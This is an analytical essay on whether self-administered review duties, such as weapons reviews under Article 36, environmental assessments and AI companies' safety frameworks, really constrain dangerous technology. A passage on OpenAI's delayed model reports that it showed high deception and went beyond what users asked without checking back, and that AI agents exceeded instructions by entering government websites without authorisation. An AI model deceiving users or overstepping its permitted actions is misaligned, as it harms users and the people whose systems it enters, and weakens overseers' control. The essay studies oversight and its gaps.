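# Do Self-Administered Review Obligations Constrain Dangerous Technology?

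## What is a self-administered review obligation, and what would it mean for one to work?

Under a self-administered review obligation, the party that wants to go ahead with a technology or project must assess how dangerous it is. Governments place such duties on their armed forces, mining companies and chemical plants, and several AI companies have promised something similar for the models they train. The state, agency or company that does the assessment is the reviewing party, and it has a stake in the result.

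That double role invites suspicion, but it has a practical reason, which is that the people who run a dangerous operation usually know more about it than any regulator. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give the example of research laboratories, whose chemical wastes vary from one experiment to the next. To write detailed rules for every laboratory, a regulator would need a vast amount of constantly changing information, most of which the laboratories already have.

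When a defence ministry wants a new missile, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the missile's use in some or all circumstances. This is called a weapons review. In Britain, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), serving military lawyers review weapons at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. The lawyers read trial results, including those from live firings, and send a draft of their advice to the procurement team, which checks that they have understood the technology. Two lawyers sign the final advice, which may limit how forces can use the weapon.

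A company that wants to mine copper faces a different procedure. Most countries require an environmental impact assessment, a study of the project's likely environmental effects, before the government approves the mine. The company typically hires consultants to estimate how much water the mine will draw and where its waste will go. It then submits the study to a permitting authority, which makes the decision.

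In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. An adverse finding is a result like this one, which counts in favour of stopping, delaying or changing a technology. OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided to hold the model back.

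### Five questions

These arrangements differ in who writes the standard, who decides whether the duty applies, who carries out the review, who sees the result and who can act on it. The table compares British weapons reviews, a typical environmental assessment and one AI safety framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on these points. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them.

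| | Weapons review (Britain) | Environmental assessment (typical) | AI safety framework (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | International law sets the legal test; each state chooses its own method | Legislature and environmental regulator | The company |
| Who decides whether the duty applies? | The ministry's lawyers | The law's list of project types, or the permitting authority | The company, on top of a fixed schedule of reports every three to six months |
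| Who carries out the review? | The ministry's lawyers | The developer, often through consultants it pays | The company's staff |
| Who sees the result? | The ministry; much of the material is secret | The authority and usually the public | Staff, board and an oversight trust; the public gets a redacted version |
| Who can act on it? | The ministry | The permitting authority and often the courts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

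The trigger is the condition that decides whether a review must happen at all. When British military lawyers conclude that an item such as a tactical radio falls outside Article 36, they write what the ministry calls a "non-review" and keep it on file. Anthropic's policy required an extra written case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) once a model crossed a certain capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework promises stronger safeguards or a halt. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. Both judgements may well have been right, but in each case the party that would have been bound by the duty decided whether it applied. This matters because even a demanding review constrains very little if it is rarely triggered.

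Environmental assessment differs most from the other two in the last row. The mining company writes the study, but it cannot grant its own permit. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the trust, but need their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy also requires external verification, a check by someone the reviewing party does not control, in two cases. The first is when the trust asks for it. The second is when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions.

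### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Weapons reviews and environmental assessments are required by law, whereas AI safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. The first appeared in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers signed a commitment to publish frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A company that makes a voluntary promise can also rewrite it. Anthropic, which still describes its policy as voluntary, issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Changes need only the approval of its board, in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

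Legislators have started to turn these promises into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to tell how such laws would affect companies' practices or actual risk. Anthropic currently has both kinds of commitment, and it addresses its SB 53 obligations in documents separate from its voluntary policy.

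Legal review obligations are not always stronger than voluntary ones. No international body checks whether states comply with Article 36. Since 1989, Massachusetts has required firms to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but, as Coglianese and Nash point out, the law does not require them to follow the plan. By contrast, Ford, a private company, told its main suppliers in 1999 to adopt a standard environmental management system, and a supplier that refused risked losing its place on Ford's preferred list.

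### Three tests of success

The easiest test of a review obligation is whether the review takes place, and states do not always pass it. In a 2016 briefing, the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, found that fewer than thirty states had a known process for reviewing weapons. Even a state with a process may fail to carry out a review. The British armed forces minister Nick Harvey told members of parliament that a review had cleared depleted uranium weapons under the Geneva Conventions, but no review had taken place, according to a *Guardian* report cited by Article 36. Harvey apologised for what he called an error made in good faith and ordered officials to conduct one.

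A harder test is whether the review changes the decision. Substantive constraint is a change in what someone builds, releases or uses that would not have happened without the review duty. Nominal compliance means completing the review on paper and then doing what was intended anyway, and to an outsider the paperwork can look identical in both cases. Coglianese and Nash raise this possibility about Ford's suppliers, which may have reorganised how they worked or may have written management plans that only looked good.

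The hardest test is whether the review reduces harm. One study that Coglianese and Nash summarise compared British industrial sites that had formal environmental management systems with similar sites that did not. The sites with these systems kept better records and trained their workers more, but they had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions, so the study did not show that the systems reduced harm.

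A review can change a decision without reducing harm. A state that gives up one missile may buy another with much the same effects, and a mining company may move its project to a country with looser rules. Anthropic argues similarly in its own policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A company that wants to keep building has an obvious interest in that argument. Even so, total risk does not depend only on one firm's restraint, so a study of that restraint cannot determine whether total risk fell.

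A review can also reduce harm without leading to a refusal. Limiting where forces may fire a weapon, or moving a waste dam further from a river, would count as substantive constraint. Anyone who counts only cancelled projects will miss such changes.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to judging whether weapons reviews work. The reviews deal with classified material, and the UK Ministry of Defence says openness about them will always be limited. The group Article 36 found no good evidence that national reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service, but this is weaker evidence against the reviews than it first seems. States have no duty to publish their reviews, so outsiders would see little evidence of rejections even if rejections were common.

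In a good study, researchers look for records that the reviewing party did not choose to release, such as court files, declassified papers and inspectors' notes. They ask for the review itself, because anyone who relied on the minister's word would have counted the depleted uranium review as complete. They count the reviews they could not see as unknown and do not assume that these resemble the published ones.

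Even full access would not reveal the weapons that nobody proposed. British reviewing lawyers stay in constant contact with procurement teams so that they can raise concerns before the ministry wastes money. If this works well, engineers drop or alter bad designs early, and the formal reviews approve nearly everything. Reviewers who approved designs without scrutiny would also approve nearly everything, so the approval rate alone provides almost no evidence of which kind of review a ministry has.

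It is hard to tell whether a review duty works because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Coglianese and Nash illustrate the difficulty with Louisiana Pacific, a wood products company. One of its plants found a way to recycle wood chips after adopting an environmental management system. But the company had adopted the system after the US Environmental Protection Agency took it to court over unlawful air releases, so the lawsuit may have caused both the system and the improvement.

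OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same question. OpenAI changed its decision and cited its test results as the reason. But it announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet the US president, and a week after it had paused training of its most advanced models. By then it had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It is unclear whether the company would have acted on the same test results at a less eventful time.

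To better estimate what would have happened without a review, researchers can compare early designs with final ones and check whether each change came before or after the review. They can also compare projects just large enough to trigger a review with projects just too small, which should otherwise be much alike. Where one state adopts a review law and its neighbour does not, they can follow similar firms in both states before and after its adoption.

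Voluntary schemes also have a selection effect, because careful firms are more likely to join. Members would therefore look better than non-members even if membership did nothing. Political scientists have debated the same problem in treaties for decades. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties but warned against inferring much from this compliance, since states tend to write and sign treaties that require little of them.

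von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, worked through one case in detail, a commitment under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty not to restrict certain foreign payments. The data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in about 26% of the yearly observations, and countries that had not signed did so in about 76%. That gap of 50 percentage points has two possible components:

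*observed gap = effect of signing + gap that would have existed anyway*

The timing suggests that the pre-existing gap was large. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31%. With other measured factors held equal, countries in the four years before signing behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. Von Stein then used a statistical model meant to capture causes that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, and concluded that the legal obligation itself did little to constrain countries.

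Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, disputed this. They reasonably argued that a treaty can attract states that already behave well and also hold them to that behavior later, so evidence of selection does not rule out constraint. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, a technique called matching, they found a substantial effect close to the one Simmons had estimated in 2000. Matching has its own weakness, since researchers can match states only on characteristics they have measured.

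Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to reduce that weakness by estimating states' preferences about treaties and matching on those as well. Lupu found that joining the convention on discrimination against women appeared to improve women's rights significantly, while joining the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no significant effect on violent practices such as torture. For self-review, this suggests that any plain comparison of members with non-members is unreliable. A good study also checks how members behaved before they joined and tests whether its result holds under a different method. Compulsory duties are easier to study because reluctant firms have to take part too.

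The last problem is that the data can come from the firms being evaluated. Coglianese and Nash cite studies in Pennsylvania and Mexico in which managers with environmental management systems reported better environmental performance. These managers were judging their own work, so the studies share the bias that makes self-review doubtful. Some research that relied on emissions figures also found improvements, though a study of car assembly plants found none. Emissions figures are not always independent either, since US law requires firms to report their own toxic releases.

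The remedy is a measurement that the firm does not control, such as an air monitor at the factory fence or an unannounced inspection. Researchers can then compare it with the firm's own figures. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found few external assessments of whether AI developers followed their safety frameworks, and no standardised outside audits.

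## Why would a government or company ever rule against itself?

A review duty may require a company or ministry to produce the evidence that stops its own project. A simple model shows when producing it would be in the company's or ministry's interest.

Suppose a company must review a new chemical process before starting production. Let B be its gain from going ahead and q the chance that the process causes a disaster. L is the part of the damage that the company itself would bear, for example through lawsuits and lost customers. If the company skips or falsifies the review, p is the chance that someone finds out, and F is the penalty. Going ahead brings in B and costs the company qL + pF on average, while stopping brings in nothing. An honest adverse finding therefore pays only when

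*qL + pF > B*

Suppose, using invented figures, that B is 100 million, q is 1%, L is 2 billion, p is 10% and F is 1 million. The company's expected share of the damage is 20 million and its expected penalty is 100,000. The total of 20.1 million is about a fifth of its gain, so the company goes ahead. It would do so even if the disaster cost 20 billion in total, which would make the expected damage to everyone 200 million, twice the company's gain.

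The table shows how large the fine has to be in this example before honesty pays.

| Loss the company itself bears (L) | 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance | Certain discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 800 million | 160 million | 80 million |
| 500 million | 950 million | 190 million | 95 million |
| Nothing | 1 billion | 200 million | 100 million |

With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must exceed 800 million, which is 800 times the fine in the example. Few legislatures would set such a fine, and a company worth 300 million couldn't pay it. Raising a fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence, so the government can only try to raise the chance of discovery.

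A stricter standard can backfire if the expected penalty stays the same. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, cites a result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a regulator tightens a standard, the cost of meeting it rises steeply, while the expected cost of ignoring it stays roughly constant. The firms that still comply do better, but more firms ignore the standard, and at some point overall performance gets worse.

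### When the harm falls on someone else

L is largest when the victims are the company's own customers and know who harmed them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that a food company known to make people ill will not stay in business for long. But they add that contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, which weakens the incentive to prevent it.

Foreign victims usually have less power over the reviewing party than customers do. They can't vote its government out, and they may struggle to sue in its courts. People not yet born can do neither, and by the time the harm reaches them, the officials who approved the technology will have retired. Companies also discount distant losses. At 5% a year, a loss of 2 billion in 50 years is worth about 174 million today, and a 1% chance of it is worth less than 2 million.

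If L is zero, q drops out of the inequality, leaving only pF > B. The company's most profitable choice would be the same whether the reviewers found a 1% or a 50% chance of disaster. The review would affect the decision only through the penalty for faking the review.

Weapons come close to this case, because states build them to harm foreigners. But an enemy may respond with a similar weapon, and other governments may stop trusting a state that breaks its promises. Chayes and Chayes note in *On Compliance* (1993) that even realists, who expect states to follow their own interests, now count reciprocity and reputation among the reasons to keep a treaty.

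### Learning something useful

The model assumes the company already knows q, but often the purpose of a review is to find it out. Suppose the 1% in the example is an average over a 90% chance that the process is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that it has a flaw which makes disaster 10% likely. If the company finds the flaw, its own expected loss is 200 million, so it stops without any threat of a fine. On average, looking for the flaw is worth 10 million to the company. If a review costs 15 million, the company won't pay for one voluntarily, but if the law requires one, the company will act on what it finds.

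Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its risks and write a plan but leaves the method and the result to the firm. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish between deciding to plan and deciding to carry out the plan. Some firms would not pay for planning on their own but would profit from carrying out the plan once they had it. For these firms, the government only has to require planning, which is the theory behind the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. For other firms, the safety measures cost more than they save, so the government also has to enforce the plan. They think the most common case is probably a firm that would neither plan nor follow through without pressure.

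Managers can know surprisingly little about their own operations. Coglianese and Nash write that when US companies first had to publish their toxic releases, some managers were shocked to learn that their firms were at or near the top of the government's list of polluters. Those firms then set goals, trained staff and monitored their emissions. But publication also exposed them to outside pressure, so what the managers learned may not fully explain why the firms acted.

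A duty to act on the findings can also make firms avoid looking. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so it is willing to spend up to $100,000 on planning. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $2 million measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it, planning has an expected loss of $100,000 even before the cost of the planning itself. The firm would then rather not plan, and if it already has, it has a reason to hide the result. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator who enforces plans must also be able to examine the planning and the data behind it.

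Unfortunately, that is hardest to do in the industries where they recommend this kind of regulation, which are those where firms differ too much for one technical rule and the government can't cheaply measure the harm. If the government can't measure the harm, it will also struggle to catch a false review, so p is likely to be low.

### People inside the organisation

The inequality treats a company as a single decision-maker that weighs penalties against profits. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast this view with regulation that targets how managers run the firm. The people in a company do not share equally in its gains and losses, and a law can use that difference.

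Braithwaite's proposal, enforced self-regulation, is designed to do this. Each company writes its own safety rules, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company then sets up an independent group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors check mainly that the group is independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and a director who fails to is criminally liable. The director would receive little of B but would face a serious personal penalty, so honesty may be in the director's interest even when it isn't in the company's.

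Braithwaite found that in some American drug companies, the head of quality control signed a written decision on every batch, and only the company president could overrule it, also in writing. A marketing manager might badly want to release a doubtful batch. But one batch mattered little to the president, who would be personally responsible for overruling the decision if patients were seriously injured.

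Insiders can also be better at finding problems than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff were recording weak samples as full strength and slipped in weak samples to catch them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do.

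A duty to review can also create professional obligations. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each firm's plan, so at least one person has a professional standing to protect. In the drug companies Braithwaite studied, compliance staff generally gained prestige and promotion by finding and correcting problems.

This evidence comes largely from interviews with executives, who had reason to describe their firms favourably. Braithwaite also admits that managers could punish a troublesome compliance group by cutting its budget or reshuffling its staff, and that company lawyers would try to write loopholes into the rules. The proposal, which Ayres and Braithwaite later revised and expanded for a book, helps explain how a company could rule against itself, but it depends on an agency that reads the reports and prosecutes directors who fail to send them.

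### Symbolic compliance

A more pessimistic theory comes from sociology. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation with the expected offices and policies looks legitimate, which helps it attract money and support. If the procedures would interfere with its daily work, the organisation keeps the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling.

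Lauren Edelman applied this idea to law in a 1992 study of how American employers responded to civil rights legislation. The law was vague about what employers had to do, and enforcement was weak. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed good faith without necessarily changing who got hired. The staff of these offices then helped define what counted as compliance. Review duties are often vague and weakly enforced too, so the theory predicts that organizations will set up many review committees but rarely change their decisions as a result.

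Symbolic compliance can happen without anyone lying, because reviewers may do careful work that no decision-maker uses. The inequality, by contrast, predicts that a company will skip or falsify a review when honesty costs too much. Some firms may also adopt safety programmes just for publicity. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when no one enforces the plans, some firms will be tempted "to have their cake and pollute too."

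One American weapons programme shows how hard it can be to tell which of these is going on. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, but Congress insisted that its tests stay within the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited testing components of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to review every proposed test against a set of detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the lawyers applied these rules conscientiously. They usually cleared a test because low power or some other design limit kept the device from working as a real component. But the rules were secret, outsiders could not necessarily see the limits, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

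A review constrained the technology if engineers weakened their devices to satisfy the lawyers, but compliance was only symbolic if the devices were going to be that weak anyway. Comparing early and final designs could show which happened. A review is also more likely to be working if reviewers take part before the organisation commits its money and managers rarely overturn their refusals. It is more likely to be symbolic if it comes after the money is committed, or if creating a review office doesn't change what the organisation approves.

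### Do states mean to comply?

Scholars of treaties have had a similar debate. Chayes and Chayes hold that states generally intend to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and afterwards officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider each time whether following it is worthwhile. Officials also feel bound by law. When states fall short, it is often because the text is ambiguous or because they lack the capacity to do what they promised. A government that agrees to cut sulphur emissions, for instance, must pass laws, write regulations and then control power stations and drivers, which takes money and expertise. Some treaties also require social and economic changes that take time.

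Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply as a background assumption that no statistical test could confirm or refute. To support this assumption, they cite a survey of two hundred years of US foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to honour it.

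That small number also fits the opposing view. Downs and colleagues argue that compliance looks high because treaties require little. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music. States that avoid demanding treaties will likewise seldom face an inconvenient promise. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

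Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need heavier punishment, as in the inequality. In one worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A 5% cut holds if each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs for two periods. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%, which requires a threat to end cooperation permanently.

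If Chayes and Chayes are right, there should be many demanding treaties that work without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues looked at arms control and found mostly shallow ones. SALT II, for example, left room for the superpowers' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The later START agreement cut warheads by 40% and had no provision for enforcement, which seems to count against Downs and colleagues. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. That's a fair point, but it leaves unclear whether START, one of the best counterexamples to their argument, really is one.

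Both sides can cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Negotiators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which were expensive but easy to check. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Violations became both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case can't show which change mattered more.

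Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time. If states comply more after receiving money, training or clearer rules, while penalties stay the same, that supports Chayes and Chayes. Evidence that capable states break clear rules whenever they have much to gain, or that compliance falls as obligations become more demanding, supports Downs and colleagues. Chayes and Chayes's view implies that states without a weapons review process mostly lack lawyers and technical staff, and would start reviewing if they had help. If Downs and colleagues are right, rich arms producers with plenty of lawyers would readily review weapons they could do without, but would skip or soften reviews of the weapons they most wanted.

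## Do governments review new weapons, and has a review ever stopped one?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but that researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that review their new weapons. Among governments that review weapons, some routinely limit how their forces may use them. There is much less evidence that a review has stopped a weapon altogether, partly because a ministry can drop a doubtful weapon before anyone records a refusal.

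### What Article 36 requires

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. It therefore covers missiles bought abroad as well as those a state designs itself, and it starts while engineers are still exploring an idea.

Reviewers must test a weapon against every rule of international law that binds their state. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how Norway does this. Its reviewers first check whether the weapon is one that treaties ban outright, such as an antipersonnel mine or a chemical weapon. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. They also look for conditions that should limit its use.

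Those limits matter because the treaty requires states to determine whether a weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". A state must give up a weapon that would be illegal in every circumstance, but it can field one with restrictions if it would be illegal only in some. Belgium's reviewers consider only the normal and foreseeable use of a weapon, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

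The treaty lets states decide how to conduct reviews, whether to publish them and how to check them. It doesn't require a permanent reviewer. Buchan thinks a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser, though probably not for a complicated AI system.

Governments also disagree about what they have to review. Germany holds that the Protocol's new rules cover only conventional weapons, which would exclude nuclear ones. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems. Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, a term that many lawyers apply to equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Israel's Lavender system, for example, combined data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets, and officers made the final decisions. Buchan classes Lavender as a means of warfare, which a party to the Protocol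 would have to review, but a state that reviews only weapons might never examine such a system.

### Does the duty bind states outside the Protocol?

Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol. They could still have a duty to review weapons under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

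Buchan sees two problems with calling Article 36 customary law: most parties to the Protocol probably don't comply with it, and the only states outside it known for reviewing weapons don't accept a legal duty to do so. The United States treats reviews as a matter of policy and has denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them obligatory.

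The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, instead derives a duty to check new weapons from the Geneva Conventions themselves, which practically every state has joined. The Conventions oblige states to respect the laws of war and ensure that others respect them. Buchan agrees but thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36, requiring a review only before a weapon reaches the battlefield and only against the laws of war. On that reading, a state outside the Protocol could lawfully wait until it had paid for the weapon, when an adverse finding would be most expensive.

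### Who reviews, and does anyone have to listen?

Britain relies on serving military lawyers, whereas Belgium gives the job to a commission, which the head of its armed forces established in 2002.

A Belgian officer who runs a weapons programme must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible and hand over all available information. The department head decides whether the item counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. If it does, the case goes to a commission with six permanent members: a legal adviser as chair, a secretary from the legal department, a military doctor, and advisers on the law of armed conflict, weapons treaties, and research and technology. The experts responsible for the programme also take part, and the commission can run its own tests.

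The secretary then drafts the advice. The commission usually needs to be unanimous, but when its members disagree, it sets out their different opinions. The department head adds a view and sends everything to the Chief of Defence, who does not have to follow the advice but usually does.

In the United States, each armed service relies on its own lawyers rather than a central commission. The office of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's top uniformed lawyer, reviews the Army's weapons. Pentagon policy requires purchases to comply with the law, so an adverse legal opinion should in principle block a purchase.

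The table shows how six other procedures, as Boulanin and Verbruggen described them in 2017, handled an adverse finding.

| Country | Who reviews | Does the opinion bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Six-member commission, mostly defence staff and lawyers | No, but the Chief of Defence usually follows it |
| Germany | Steering group in the ministry, led by its lawyers | Yes, unless someone overrules it |
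| Netherlands | Working group and a commission of senior officials | The minister decides, and that decision binds the forces |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Yes, with no appeal |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, with a committee for difficult cases | No, but the committee's view carries significant weight |
| Sweden | Independent delegation chosen by the government | No, and the agency can appeal to the government |

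None of these countries gives a veto to a reviewer outside the defence establishment. Sweden's delegation is the most independent, but it can only advise, and it relies on documents and tests from the agency that wants the weapon. New Zealand's reviewer can block a weapon but works for the defence force. These descriptions come from the governments' own answers to a questionnaire, so any statement that commanders usually follow the advice is self-reported.

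### How many states comply?

In the mid-2000s, nine of the Protocol's 166 parties, or about 5%, were known to have formal, full-time review programmes. In 2016, the group Article 36 counted fewer than thirty states using a looser test, which included any known review process. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described nine procedures in a compendium that was not a full count. It did not cover Australia, for instance, which has since published a guide to its reviews.

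Buchan's figure of fewer than 20 appeared in 2026 but comes from a 2019 article. It counts countries known to conduct reviews, which is a different measure from having a full-time programme or a written procedure. The figures therefore can't show whether compliance has risen or fallen. They also leave out any country that reviews its weapons in secret. But even if there were as many secret reviewers as known ones, the total would be under 40.

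The share of new weapons that get some kind of review is probably higher than the share of states that conduct reviews, because the known reviewers include major arms producers such as the United States, Britain and Germany. But a state that imports a weapon still has its own duty to review it under Article 36, and its legal obligations may differ from those of the country that made the weapon.

Some rich states were slow to organize weapons reviews after joining the Protocol. We wouldn't expect this if states failed to comply mainly because they lacked lawyers and technical staff, as Chayes and Chayes's theory would suggest. Switzerland joined in 1982 but did not review weapons systematically until 2007. Belgium joined in 1986 and created its review commission in 2002. Germany joined in 1991 and set up a permanent steering group only in 2015, although it had conducted reviews in another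 format before then.

These delays don't clearly support Downs and colleagues either, because nothing suggests that Switzerland or Belgium was protecting a weapon it badly wanted. A simpler explanation is that nobody was checking, so the work had low priority.

The earliest reviewers raise the selection problem again. Sweden started reviewing weapons in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, and the Netherlands created its commission in 1978, nine years before it joined. The treaty can't have caused Sweden to start, although it may have helped to keep the practice going. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks on autonomous weapons that year, records Ukraine's delegate saying that some parties had no review procedure while some states outside the Protocol had effective ones. The delegate concluded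 that there was no straightforward connection between joining the Protocol and reviewing weapons.

### What have reviews changed?

The best evidence of limits on use comes from the Netherlands. Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. By 2017 they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence and bind all the armed forces.

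This is moderate evidence that the reviews impose substantive constraints. It covers nearly all of one country's reviews, and the conditions are legally binding within the military. But the account comes from the Dutch authorities and doesn't list the conditions. Some may have only repeated what the law or the manufacturer's manual already required, in which case the review changed little.

Belgium's Royal Military Academy fired projectiles from weapons intended not to kill at stand-ins for the human body and modelled the impacts on computers. Based on these studies, the commission recommended guidelines for soldiers, including safety distances. This case is easier to trace than the Dutch conditions because the type of weapon, the tests and the resulting advice are on record. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not report whether soldiers kept to the distances, so the case shows that a review produced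 limits but not that they prevented any injuries.

The evidence for outright rejection is weaker. Dutch officials warn the requesting branch early if the decision is likely to be negative, and the branch can then withdraw its request or propose another weapon. This practice could stop many weapons without a formal rejection, or it could be very rare. The published account gives no numbers or examples.

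If a weapon fails the legal test, Sweden's delegation must encourage the agency to redesign it or restrict its use. This requirement doesn't show that an agency has ever done so. Sweden would be a good place to look for a case, because the delegation handled only two or three reviews a year and the public can request its unclassified documents. New Zealand's freedom of information law may also allow access to some reviews.

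### The case of blinding lasers

In the 1980s, the US Army was interested in lasers that could damage enemy soldiers' eyes. No treaty specifically banned them, so American military lawyers had to apply the general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

In a 1988 opinion, US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against people would be lawful. They compared blindness with the other injuries soldiers risk in modern battle, many of which kill or maim, and decided that blinding did not cause unnecessary suffering. Critics, including the ICRC, thought this comparison missed how severely sudden, permanent blindness disables a person.

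Governments settled the matter in October 1995 by adopting a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not ban lasers with other legitimate military uses, such as measuring distance, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. The Pentagon had renounced blinding lasers shortly before governments adopted the protocol, and that autumn the Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been developing.

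The timing suggests that diplomatic pressure, not the legal review, stopped the weapon. The lawyers may not have been careless or dishonest, since they had to apply the law as it stood in 1988, seven years before the specific ban. But "unnecessary suffering" is a vague standard, and they interpreted it to allow their own army's weapon. No outside body could overrule them, so their interpretation stood until governments wrote a clearer rule.

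A review can partly guard against this by considering how the law may change. Norway's reviewers consider rules that they expect to bind the country soon, and New Zealand's consider likely developments in the law of armed conflict. Belgium's reviewers do not consider future law, though they can reopen a case when new information appears. In 1994, a reviewer who considered future law might have warned an army against spending more on blinding lasers, but a ban would have been much harder to predict in 1988.

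### What does AI change?

A reviewer can fire a new artillery shell many times and reasonably expect the next shell to behave the same way. Buchan gives several reasons why AI is harder to test this way. Engineers often can't explain why a system identified one object as a tank and another as a bus. Its training data may not match the conditions in which soldiers use it. An enemy can alter an object's appearance to fool it, and some systems continue to learn after they enter service.

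Testing helps, but ruling out rare mistakes takes many trials. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of identifying every target correctly in 300 independent trials. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result applies to combat only if the trials resemble it, and the weather, terrain and enemy tactics may all be different.

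Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, reviewers may have to restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings or use under direct human control. If no restriction is adequate, reviewers may have to reject it. The standard is demanding, but the experts may work for the company that sells the weapon or the agency that wants it.

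### When does an update need a new review?

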